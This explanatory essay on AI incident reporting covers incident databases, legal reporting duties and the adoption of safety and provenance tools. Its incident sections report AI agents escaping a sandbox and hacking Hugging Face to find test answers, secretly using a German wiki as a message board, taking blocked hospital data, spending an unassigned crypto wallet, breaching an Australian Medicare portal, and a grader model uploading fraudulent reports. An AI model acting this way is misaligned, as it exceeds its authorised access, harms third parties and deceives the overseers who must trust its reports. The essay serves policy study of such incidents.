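By May 2026 the AI Incident Database held 6,173 reports, up from 4,743 in March 2025. Over roughly the same period, the number of incidents grew from 962 to more than 1,300. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that there were more incidents in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024. Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors, told Booth that the increase partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI.

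This effect can be large. If journalists covered 2% of AI harms one year and 3% the next, the count would rise by 50% even if the number of harms stayed the same. The count would also change if readers submitted more articles or editors had more time to search for them.

Even a real increase in harm may mean only that people are using AI more, not that it is becoming more dangerous to use. McGregor compares this with counting road accidents per mile. If more self-driving cars are on the road, the number of crashes could rise even as the cars get safer per mile. For chatbots, the nearest equivalent to miles would be conversations, which only the companies can count.

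The mix of incidents is skewed as well. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which reclassifies the database's entries, attributes about half of reported incidents to systems that generate images, video or voices. A fake video of a film star easily becomes news, but a person whom a hiring program unfairly rejects may never learn of it. Almost all the reports are in English, and a few editors submitted a large share of them. Seven incidents involve police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound, and Richards and colleagues suspect that this reflects the editors' interests.

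### Who uses the data

Many people outside the AI companies rely on the AI Incident Database (AIID). McGregor (2026), in *Funding the AIID*, writes that *The Guardian* used its analysis to report that deepfake fraud had reached an industrial scale. The OECD drew on the project for its common framework for reporting incidents, which prompted work on incident standards at ISO, the international standards body, and ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body. McGregor also lists central banks, consultants and teachers among those who depend on the data, though he doesn't name the banks.

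The website had more than 400,000 active users in 2025. That November, it sent out enough data to copy the whole database nearly 80,000 times, but McGregor suspects that some of the visitors were AI agents.

McGregor originally intended the database for product managers, risk officers and engineers, who could check what had gone wrong with similar systems before building their own. There is much less evidence of this use. Several critics cited by Richards and colleagues argue that news reports don't contain enough technical detail to prevent a repeat. Official investigations can supply that detail. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian for the first time, regulators published their findings, and a researcher identified 24 separate sources of risk from the public record. Few entries in the database have a comparable public record to draw on.

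### Five official responses

In December 2022, the database added a way to record companies' own accounts of incidents, an idea taken from computer security. A good account would explain what happened, why, and what the company was doing to prevent a repeat.

Richards and colleagues examined the 163 reports that editors had tagged as responses by March 2025, which covered 48 incidents. They found that 97% did not meet the database's own definition of a response, leaving about five official statements from a developer or deployer. The others recorded the reactions of victims and legislators, or quotations that reporters got from companies, which often blamed someone else. For example, when a hospital found that an algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, a spokesperson for the algorithm's developer said that customers could tailor the model.

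The official statements included a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch, and a report from the maker of a security robot that had collided with a toddler in a shopping centre. The companies promised to improve but did not explain what they had learned or would do differently.

Some companies may have published useful accounts that nobody submitted, so the true number of responses could be higher. But McGregor agrees that developers contribute very little. He had hoped that companies and governments would run their own incident databases and share the contents. In June 2026 he wrote that this shared system "has not materialized in the way we hoped".

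### Why companies avoid a written record

McGregor's explanation starts with lawsuits. Suppose engineers discover that their company's chatbot gave 40 users dangerous medical advice. They write a careful report that traces the cause to a change in training and mentions that a colleague had warned about it in March. Other developers could use the report to avoid the same mistake.

If one of the 40 users sues, however, her lawyer can demand the report. It would help her prove that she was harmed, which she must do to win damages, and that the company caused the harm and had a warning. So the company that understands a failure best has a strong reason not to write it down, and an even stronger reason not to send it to a public database.

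The risk has become more concrete. In March 2026 a US jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and roughly 2,000 similar suits were waiting on the result. McGregor also points to product liability suits against OpenAI and to Character.AI's settlement over a teenager's suicide. He says many companies collect complaints and bug reports but avoid calling them records of harm.

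Governments could collect the data instead, but McGregor thinks they will find it much easier to start with security data. A list of software weaknesses helps both companies and their customers, while a list of injuries caused by products exposes powerful companies to lawsuits, so they will probably fight it. The US consumer product regulator's authority to publish such information is still contested.

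### Aviation and software as precedents

Aviation reporting supports this explanation, because the law protects people who report. Since 1976, pilots and other aviation workers in the United States have been able to report mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA runs. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator generally won't penalise someone for an unintentional violation that they reported promptly. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. US law also keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident out of lawsuits for damages, although plaintiffs can still use the underlying facts.

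McGregor attributes aviation's success to a "blameless safety culture", but these legal protections probably made that culture much easier to build, and AI developers have no equivalent protections.

In computer security, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each known software flaw a single shared reference number. An entry describes a flaw, often before it has harmed anyone, so it is less useful than an incident report to someone suing for damages. The company also benefits from disclosing a flaw, because customers need to know about it to install the repair, and an outsider who found it may publish it anyway.

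Much AI harm doesn't fit this model. A voice generator that helps a fraudster imitate somebody's son may be working as designed, so there may be no fault to repair. McGregor's partial answer is to treat misuse as a security incident when the model was supposed to refuse the request. That would cover a user who tricks a chatbot into helping with a scam, but not a hiring system that favours men. A government that follows his advice to start with security would get useful data sooner, but it could spend years collecting the kinds of incident that companies least mind reporting.

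Companies do publish some incidents, so fear of lawsuits can't be the whole explanation. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* drew 21 cases from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies in METR's review of early 2026 also shared two cases anonymously. Most of these cases involved agents misbehaving, and the companies either controlled the wording or stayed anonymous. Developers seem more willing to describe how a model behaved than how it injured a customer, which fits McGregor's account. Embarrassment and the work of writing a report probably also discourage reporting.

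McGregor recommends that companies' in-house lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. He is working on the details with Arcadia Impact, the organisation that maintained Inspect's ready-made tests. His approach could make one company's product safer but would leave its competitors and the public no better informed. Legal protection for incident reports, like aviation's, would do more, as long as it covered only the report and still let injured people prove their case from other evidence.

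### Paying for the database

The AI Incident Database has operated on a tight budget, and its hosting costs jumped in December 2025 when traffic exceeded what its servers could handle for free. A partnership begun in 2024 with the safety organisation UL Research Institutes has provided staff for editing and research. McGregor doubts that charitable grants suit routine maintenance.

McGregor wants companies that sell AI compliance services to pay for that work, starting with a one-year trial led by one of them, Trustible. Such companies already profit from the database's audience. He notes that when someone searches Google for the database's web address, companies' advertisements fill the first page.

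In return, sponsors get early access to data and "direct input into the development of the database". This input carries a risk, because a compliance firm earns more when its customers worry about AI, and some of those customers appear in the entries. The arrangement would be safer if sponsors had no say over which incidents the editors accept.

### The legal duties

Several laws now require developers to report incidents to a government, and Congress has considered two more.

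| Rule | What it covers | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents at frontier developers | 15 days from discovery, or sooner if lives are at risk | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety incidents at large frontier developers | 72 hours | Starts in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, riskiest general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | In force since August 2025; the Commission can fine companies since August 2026 |
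| EU AI Act, high-risk systems such as hiring software | Serious incidents | Usually 15 days | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 or later |
| H.R. 9333 | Flaws in AI systems | None, because reporting is voluntary | Bill, introduced on 18 June 2026 |
| H.R. 9477 | Serious incidents at developers of advanced AI | – | Bill, introduced on 25 June 2026 |

One of the two federal bills, H.R. 9333, would direct NIST, the US standards agency, to set up a voluntary programme with common definitions and a national database, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*. McGregor supports it as a way to begin with security and expand later. The other bill, H.R. 9477, would require developers to report serious safety failures and security breaches to the federal government, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring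 AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). Neither bill seems to have become law.

In California, reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Developers and members of the public can file them through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the state can share the reports with legislators and other agencies, but they are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES must send the legislature an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027.

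Nobody outside the government therefore seems to know how many reports developers have filed. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Companies could be complying without having filed any reports, because the law defines a critical safety incident so narrowly that they may have had nothing to report.

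### An escape that California's law didn't cover

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 showed how narrow the definition is. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally stop them switched off. The models were in a sandbox whose only route out was an internal service for fetching software. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that they found an unknown flaw in that service and worked their way to a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face with the help of stolen credentials, because they had reasoned that it might store the answers to their test.

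Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, then announced it on 16 July. OpenAI identified its own models as the cause days later.

A Cal OES official told the August hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. According to KQED, SB 53 covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion makes sense when researchers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in a contained test, but much less sense once the model has broken into another company that never agreed to take part.

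OpenAI has since asked California to broaden the law. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, by which it meant conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

### OpenAI's 19 cases

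Beginning in mid-May, OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that the agents had used the forum as a message board and that OpenAI stayed quiet about it for weeks. After outside researchers published the evidence, OpenAI said it had not disclosed the incident because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company also said it was "past time" to set standards for sharing such cases.

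OpenAI published its reporting standards on 16 September 2026 in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports. By 16 October the company's disclosure page listed 19 cases. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, found that most had happened in May or June but OpenAI had not discovered or disclosed them until months later.

In one incident, a model took 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially blocked it. It repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical, but continued. In another, a model paid for something during a test from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. It had found the wallet's details in public and reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned". In a third, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports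 of its findings.

These reports describe what the model did, what it wrote while doing it, and in some cases what the company changed. The AI Incident Database almost never gets this kind of detail from developers. After the hospital data case and others like it, OpenAI blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation and extended its monitoring to all such runs. Other developers can learn from that. But the framework is voluntary, so OpenAI still decides what to publish and when, as it did with the German forum.

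### Ninety-two days in Canberra

In one breach, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending hacked into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

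| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness | 88 |
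| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026). His complaint about the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email was justified. If a law with a 15-day reporting deadline had covered the breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August. A 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 15 August.

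Neither deadline would have shortened the first 54 days, because both start when the company discovers the incident. OpenAI found this one only by searching back through billions of training and evaluation runs. A deadline that starts at discovery gives careless companies an advantage over careful ones, because a company that doesn't look for incidents has nothing to report. OpenAI's proposal for compulsory monitoring would address this, and the Medicare breach would probably meet the proposal's definition. The edits to the German forum might not, if they exposed no confidential information.

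Australia was largely responsible for the last nine days of delay. OpenAI had emailed a "security vulnerability" report to an address where the public can report security weaknesses. Staff found the email about 36 hours later in a daily check, then spent days confirming the problem. McGregor is right that governments already have channels for security reports, but staff handling those channels treat such a message as a tip about a weak server, and someone also needed to recognise that an AI agent had broken into a government system on its own.

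### Combining three kinds of report

Before any of this happened, CSET proposed a broader system in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. The US government would set common minimum rules for three kinds of report. Developers would have to report certain incidents, organisations and individuals could choose to report others, and journalists, watchdogs and the public would have an easy way to submit their own reports. All reports would go to an independent body and use the same classifications.

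The argument for combining voluntary, compulsory and public reports is that each kind has weaknesses. Health care relied on voluntary reports, which missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. Compulsory reports cover only what legislators anticipated, as the Hugging Face break-in confirmed. Reports from the public catch what companies leave out but usually lack technical detail.

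The incidents of 2026 fit this argument, since no single channel would have caught them all. Outside researchers exposed the German forum, two companies gave METR cases on condition of anonymity, and OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the hospital data case. A good mandatory reporting rule could have revealed the Medicare breach weeks earlier.

A combined system would still require several design choices. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) identifies seven, including whether harm must already have occurred, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report arrives. Anonymity encourages companies to be frank but makes it harder for the public to hold them to account. One compromise would be to publish the technical cause of every serious incident promptly, and to name the company only when outsiders had been harmed or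 needed to protect themselves.

CSET also wanted an independent agency to investigate the worst incidents, as transport safety boards do. When the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's escaped agents, the company limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The two groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident. A public investigator with legal powers wouldn't have to accept those terms.

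## What separates the tools that spread from those that stalled

The table compares the cases. Signing and reading a credential have separate rows because different companies usually do them. The AI Incident Database and developers' reports on their own failures also have separate rows.

| Tool | Highest level reached | Who pays | Who mainly gains | Useful to a lone adopter? | On by default? | Legal risk for the adopter | Required by law? |
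|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing with Content Credentials | On by default in some products | Camera makers, AI companies | Viewers, professional photographers | Yes, if a client wants proof | In some AI generators and phones | Low | Signed data helps meet the marking duties; cameras in California from 2028 |
| Reading Content Credentials | Relied on, rarely | Platforms | Viewers | Hardly | In part | Low | Large platforms in California from 2027 |
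| SynthID in images and sound | On by default | AI companies | Viewers | Somewhat | Yes, at Google and for OpenAI's images | Low | A hidden mark, though not this one |
| Text watermarks | On by default | AI companies | Teachers, editors | Hardly | At four companies, with limits | Low | In the EU |
| EleutherAI harness | Relied on | Researchers | The same researchers | Yes | Doesn't apply | None apparent | No |
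| Inspect | Relied on | Mainly the UK government | Organisations that test models | Yes | Doesn't apply | None apparent | No |
| Model cards | Relied on for search | Uploaders | People choosing a model | Slightly | A template | Low | Mostly no |
| System cards | On by default | Frontier developers | Researchers, customers, regulators | Somewhat | At OpenAI and Anthropic | Penalties for misleading claims | In part, in California |
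| AI Incident Database | Relied on | Donors, volunteers | Journalists, policymakers | Yes, for readers | Doesn't apply | Low for readers | No |
| Developers' own incident reports | Available | Developers | Competitors, the public | No | No | High | Only for narrow classes of incident |

The two evaluation harnesses reached the relied-on level without any law, and a single researcher can benefit from either one without waiting for others to adopt it. Developers' incident reports have the opposite traits and the worst adoption record. The rows in between are harder to explain, but the history of the internet provides two possible explanations to test against them.

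### What internet protocols predict

The Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the internet's technical design, published Thaler and Aboba's review as RFC 5218. They conclude from eight case studies that a protocol's early success depends most on whether it meets a real need and whether early adopters benefit before everyone else joins. Ideally, every organisation that must change something gains enough to justify the change. When rival protocols meet both conditions equally well, open code and an open specification often decide the winner, while technical quality has little effect on early success.

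WEP, an early encryption method for Wi-Fi, spread despite serious faults because a network's owner could turn it on without anyone else's help and had no alternative. Multicast between networks failed even though it was efficient. It lets a video company send one copy of a stream, which routers duplicate along the way, but every router on the route has to support it. Network operators had to make changes and could lose income if they charged by the amount of data, while most of the benefit went to the applications.

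This account predicts the success of the two harnesses and the trouble with Content Credentials on social networks, where platforms are in much the same position as the multicast routers. It also predicts that security flaws wouldn't stop companies from adopting C2PA, and they haven't.

SynthID's adoption is consistent with the finding about open code, because Thaler and Aboba say openness is decisive only when rivals offer similar benefits. A free watermarking library with a public detector was available when OpenAI and Apple chose SynthID, but the library doesn't come with a place in Google Search.

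That answer also exposes a weakness in the account. "Benefit" is so broad that someone who already knows which tool spread can nearly always find a benefit it offered. Thaler and Aboba judged their cases in hindsight, and they say they included only enough to be "sufficient to justify the conclusions". Model cards are free, open and easy to adopt one at a time, yet most contain little about risk. The theory can explain this only by adding that uploaders gain too little from writing about risks. That is probably true, but nobody measured it in advance.

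### How HTTPS became normal

HTTPS, which encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, became normal faster than most security measures. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that it carried roughly 30–45% of page loads in Google's Chrome in 2015 and 95–99% by about 2020.

Before September 2015, when the non-profit Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically, a site's owner had to learn that HTTPS existed, decide it was worth having, buy a certificate for up to hundreds of dollars a year, configure the server, and renew the certificate before it expired. Three years later, Let's Encrypt issued a million certificates in one day for the first time. Let's Encrypt's *10 years* (2025) gives much of the credit to Squarespace and Shopify, which host websites and shops for other people and had built the service into their products. A shopkeeper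 using one of these hosts could get encryption without taking any of those steps.

Mirian, Thompson and colleagues (2018) scanned the million most popular websites in August 2017 for *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail*. About 60% of the top 10,000 supported HTTPS, compared with 45% of the rest. Among the smaller sites, adoption was higher when the cost was low and when a hosting company supported HTTPS automatically for free. A site's age and server software were poor predictors of adoption.

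Browser makers also pressed websites to adopt HTTPS. In early 2017, Chrome and Firefox began warning people who were about to type a password or card number into an unencrypted page. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) lists several other efforts from the same period, including a small advantage in Google's search ranking and a White House order covering federal websites. Because these efforts overlapped, nobody can say how much each contributed. The number of top websites using HTTPS by default had already doubled in the year to early 2017, so the password warnings can't explain most of that rise unless sites switched in anticipation of them.

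The history of HTTPS suggests that a default set by one company for many others will achieve more than appeals to each user. Most of the AI cases fit this pattern. The Pixel 10 signs every photograph, while owners of most professional cameras have to set up signing themselves. Anthropic's text watermark reaches customers of three cloud services because nobody has to switch it on, whereas many apps built on other companies' image models left their pictures unmarked.

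Warnings are a less promising precedent. Chrome's team waited until nearly all page loads used HTTPS before planning a warning for public sites without it. The warning, planned for October 2026, would ask users' permission before their first visit to each of these sites. In a trial, the median user saw less than one warning a week. But only 0.54% of the news pictures that IPTC checked in November 2026 had a C2PA manifest, so a browser that warned readers about every picture without one would have flagged about 199 out of 200.

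HTTPS also makes visitors safer without requiring them to read anything, because the browser checks the certificate on every visit and encrypts the connection. A provenance credential on a photograph, by contrast, helps only if a platform displays it or a person looks it up.

### Signing and reading the same credential

In four pairs of cases, some of the possible causes of adoption are the same. In the first pair, Google signs the images its AI tools make, but YouTube, which it owns, labelled only about half the AI items in Indicator's March 2026 audit. Signing and labelling rely on the same specification, and the same company is responsible for both. But signing may help Google satisfy a regulator or a professional customer, while labelling mostly benefits viewers.

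A signer also has to write only its own version of a manifest, while a platform has to read every signer's version and risks complaints about wrong labels. Platforms had little reason to build a reader before there were signed files. That was a reasonable excuse at first, but by the time of the audit OpenAI had been signing images for about two years, and Instagram still ignored OpenAI's credentials.

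California's platform rules will provide a better test. If labelling improves sharply after January 2027 without any new technology, the platforms had mainly lacked a reason to label content.

### Text watermarks before and after the EU duty

OpenAI withheld a text watermark for years, then released one in the same few months as Anthropic and Mistral, as the EU's marking duty took effect. Other conditions had also changed: Google had published a watermarking method and the results of testing it on Gemini's users, OpenAI had designed a new watermark, and the companies were moving together, which reduced the risk of losing customers to a rival with unmarked text. The law was partly responsible for that lower risk, because it bound their rivals too.

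OpenAI's release offers a much cleaner comparison, because ChatGPT's watermark is for eligible users in the EU and not for people elsewhere. The company, technology and rivals are the same in both places, and the main difference is the law. Unless OpenAI is using Europe as the first stage of a worldwide launch, this is strong evidence that the legal duty caused the release. The duty can't explain every text watermark, since Google started before it and Anthropic marks text worldwide.

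### Searched and unsearched parts of a model card

If uploaders fill in the parts of a model card that other people search, the searchable header should be more complete than the prose below it. Some of the evidence fits this prediction. By March 2025, up to a third of models on Hugging Face stated a licence, which users can filter by, while only about 2% of the cards in a 2024 count described a risk. The two counts used different sets of models, but the gap is too wide for that difference to matter much.

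Two other parts of the model card don't fit the idea that uploaders fill in what users can search by. Users can search by training dataset, but very few uploaders name one. And in 2022 about three-quarters of cards had a section on training, even though that section is mostly ordinary prose.

Effort explains more of the pattern than search does. Stating a licence takes a word or two and the training details already exist, while describing risks takes new work. Naming a dataset is also easy, but it may invite awkward questions about who owns the data. Search probably helps a little, but this pair is only weak evidence for that.

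### Test software and incident records

Several companies that share software for testing models have shared very little about the harm their products do. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, have both released testing tools or code. Sharing either one helps competitors, so competition alone doesn't explain the difference. McGregor's explanation, that companies fear lawsuits, fits better because test code is rarely evidence that its maker hurt anyone.

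Companies have other reasons to share code, though. They already write tests for their own use, so publishing them takes little extra work, and outsiders may send back fixes. Each incident, by contrast, needs a new report, which may involve a customer's private information and brings the company little in return.

Developers are more willing to report misbehaving agents than to report injuries to customers. This is better evidence for the legal explanation, because both kinds of report take work and cause embarrassment. But privacy may also play a part, and companies may not know about many of the injuries.

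### Which voluntary promises companies kept

Wang and colleagues' study of companies' promises to the White House covers a wider range of safety work than these ten cases. The companies had made eight commitments, often vaguely worded. The researchers turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched each company's own publications for evidence. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-question pairs, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

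| Commitment | Average score of the 16 companies |
|---|---|
| Watermarks and provenance | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Attacking their own models to find faults | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report faults | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

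Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run a copy. The commitment to secure them ranks last on both of the averages the study gives for it. There are two averages because the study scores Palantir at zero in the text and 100% in a table.

Low security scores may partly reflect sensible secrecy, because a company that describes its defences helps thieves. Secrecy doesn't justify low scores for rewards, where eight of the 16 companies scored zero, because outsiders can't respond to an offer they haven't heard of. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps promote the models. The researchers weren't satisfied that any of the companies was supporting efforts to help citizens understand the technology.

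The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Size and money may explain some of that gap. The promises also suited the big developers better, because some of the other signatories hardly build models and so have few weights to protect.

The scores can't show whether the promises changed anyone's behaviour. The study has no measurements from before the companies signed, and the White House set up no way to monitor them afterwards. Companies could also judge themselves generously. Salesforce, for example, counted its existing rewards for finding security bugs but did not specify that they covered its AI systems.

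Later promises also have a mixed record. Twenty companies agreed to the commitments that began at the 2024 Seoul summit, which included publishing a safety framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of them had not published one. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria. They gave the frameworks low scores and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them.

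The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the newest broad assessment of AI companies' safety. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Anthropic's grades in individual categories ranged from B+ for sharing information to D+ for "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping control of extremely capable AI. No company scored above D+ in that category.

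These grades are less objective than Wang and colleagues' scores, because each reviewer decided how much weight to give the evidence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risks from AI and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral complained that the index penalises companies that release their models openly. Mistral was one of four companies that didn't answer the institute's survey, so some of the low grades may reflect missing answers.

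The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their systems approached dangerous thresholds. This finding is easier to check than a grade because anyone can compare the old and new wording. Some of the companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. A developer that pauses alone bears all the disadvantages but shares the benefit with everyone, so on the public-good account, companies would abandon this kind of promise first.

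### Why staff leave responsible-AI tools unused

A company can officially adopt a tool while its engineers ignore it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI products. The tools in these studies include checklists, model cards and toolkits such as Microsoft's Fairlearn, which helps developers see whether a model treats some groups worse than others. Before 2022, many participants had never heard of the tools researchers showed them, but since 2023 more participants have already been using such tools.

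More than 120 of the studies mention that companies give this work a lower priority than building and launching products. Staff often have to fit fairness tests into a timetable set by others, and may face resistance if a test would delay a launch. Small companies struggle more because they have less money and fewer specialists.

Lack of knowledge is about as common a problem. In one study, developers who wanted to prevent sex bias deleted the column recording sex, although a model can often infer it from other data. In another, people ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them and used the results to justify the model. Both groups would count as successful adopters if adoption were measured by downloads.

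More than 100 of the studies describe tools that are too general for the job. A hospital and a bank need different tests for unfair treatment, and a toolkit designed for yes-or-no decisions is little help with a chatbot's long replies.

Improving a tool won't help if people don't think they need it. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) began as an effort to improve a technology organisation's templates, checklists and audits, but found that staff disengagement from the whole process mattered more than the quality of the documents. The study relied on observing meetings and only five formal interviews, so the finding may not hold elsewhere.

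People who adopt responsible-AI practices tend to choose the easier ones. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) reports a survey of product managers in which about 80% had used at least one such practice. Around 43% had taken a training course, but only 25% had audited a generative AI tool and 14% had deliberately attacked one to find its faults.

Deng and colleagues identify four things that build support inside companies: less work for staff, protection of the company's reputation and long-term profit, customer requests, and regulation. Some companies now give employees a reason to care about good documentation by counting it towards their performance targets. The first factor fits the history of HTTPS, and regulation fits that of text watermarks.

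Most of this evidence is self-reported. The review includes 106 interview studies but only two controlled experiments. People who agree to discuss responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do, so the apparent rise in use since 2023 could come partly from a change in who took part. One of the better studies avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 people in 2020 and again in 2023. They thought AI ethics had become more important, but that doesn't show that anyone ran more tests.

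### Limits of the comparison

The ten cases in the table are too few to separate this many possible causes. The two harnesses are free, useful to one person, legally safe and well maintained, so it's unclear which of those traits mattered most to their success. The cases also aren't independent. For example, the EU's marking duty affected signed metadata, SynthID and text watermarks at the same time.

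The list consists mostly of well-known tools, because a tool that nobody used leaves no audits, download figures or user complaints to study. Some of these unused tools may have been free, open and useful to a lone adopter. If so, these traits are less reliable than they appear in the table. Thaler and Aboba partly avoided this problem by including protocols that had failed.

Wide adoption doesn't necessarily reduce harm. WEP spread to many networks but protected them poorly. HTTPS stops people on the network from reading or changing a page, but the website itself can still be fraudulent. Let's Encrypt acknowledges that its certificate count measures its value only indirectly, and prefers to track the share of connections that are encrypted. For AI labels, the equivalent would be the share of AI-generated posts that carry one, which Indicator's audits estimate for their own test files. Even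 that share wouldn't show whether the labels prevent harm. Nobody seems to have measured whether fewer people lose money to voice-cloning scams, or believe a fabricated bombing was real, because a platform read a credential or a company marked its output.
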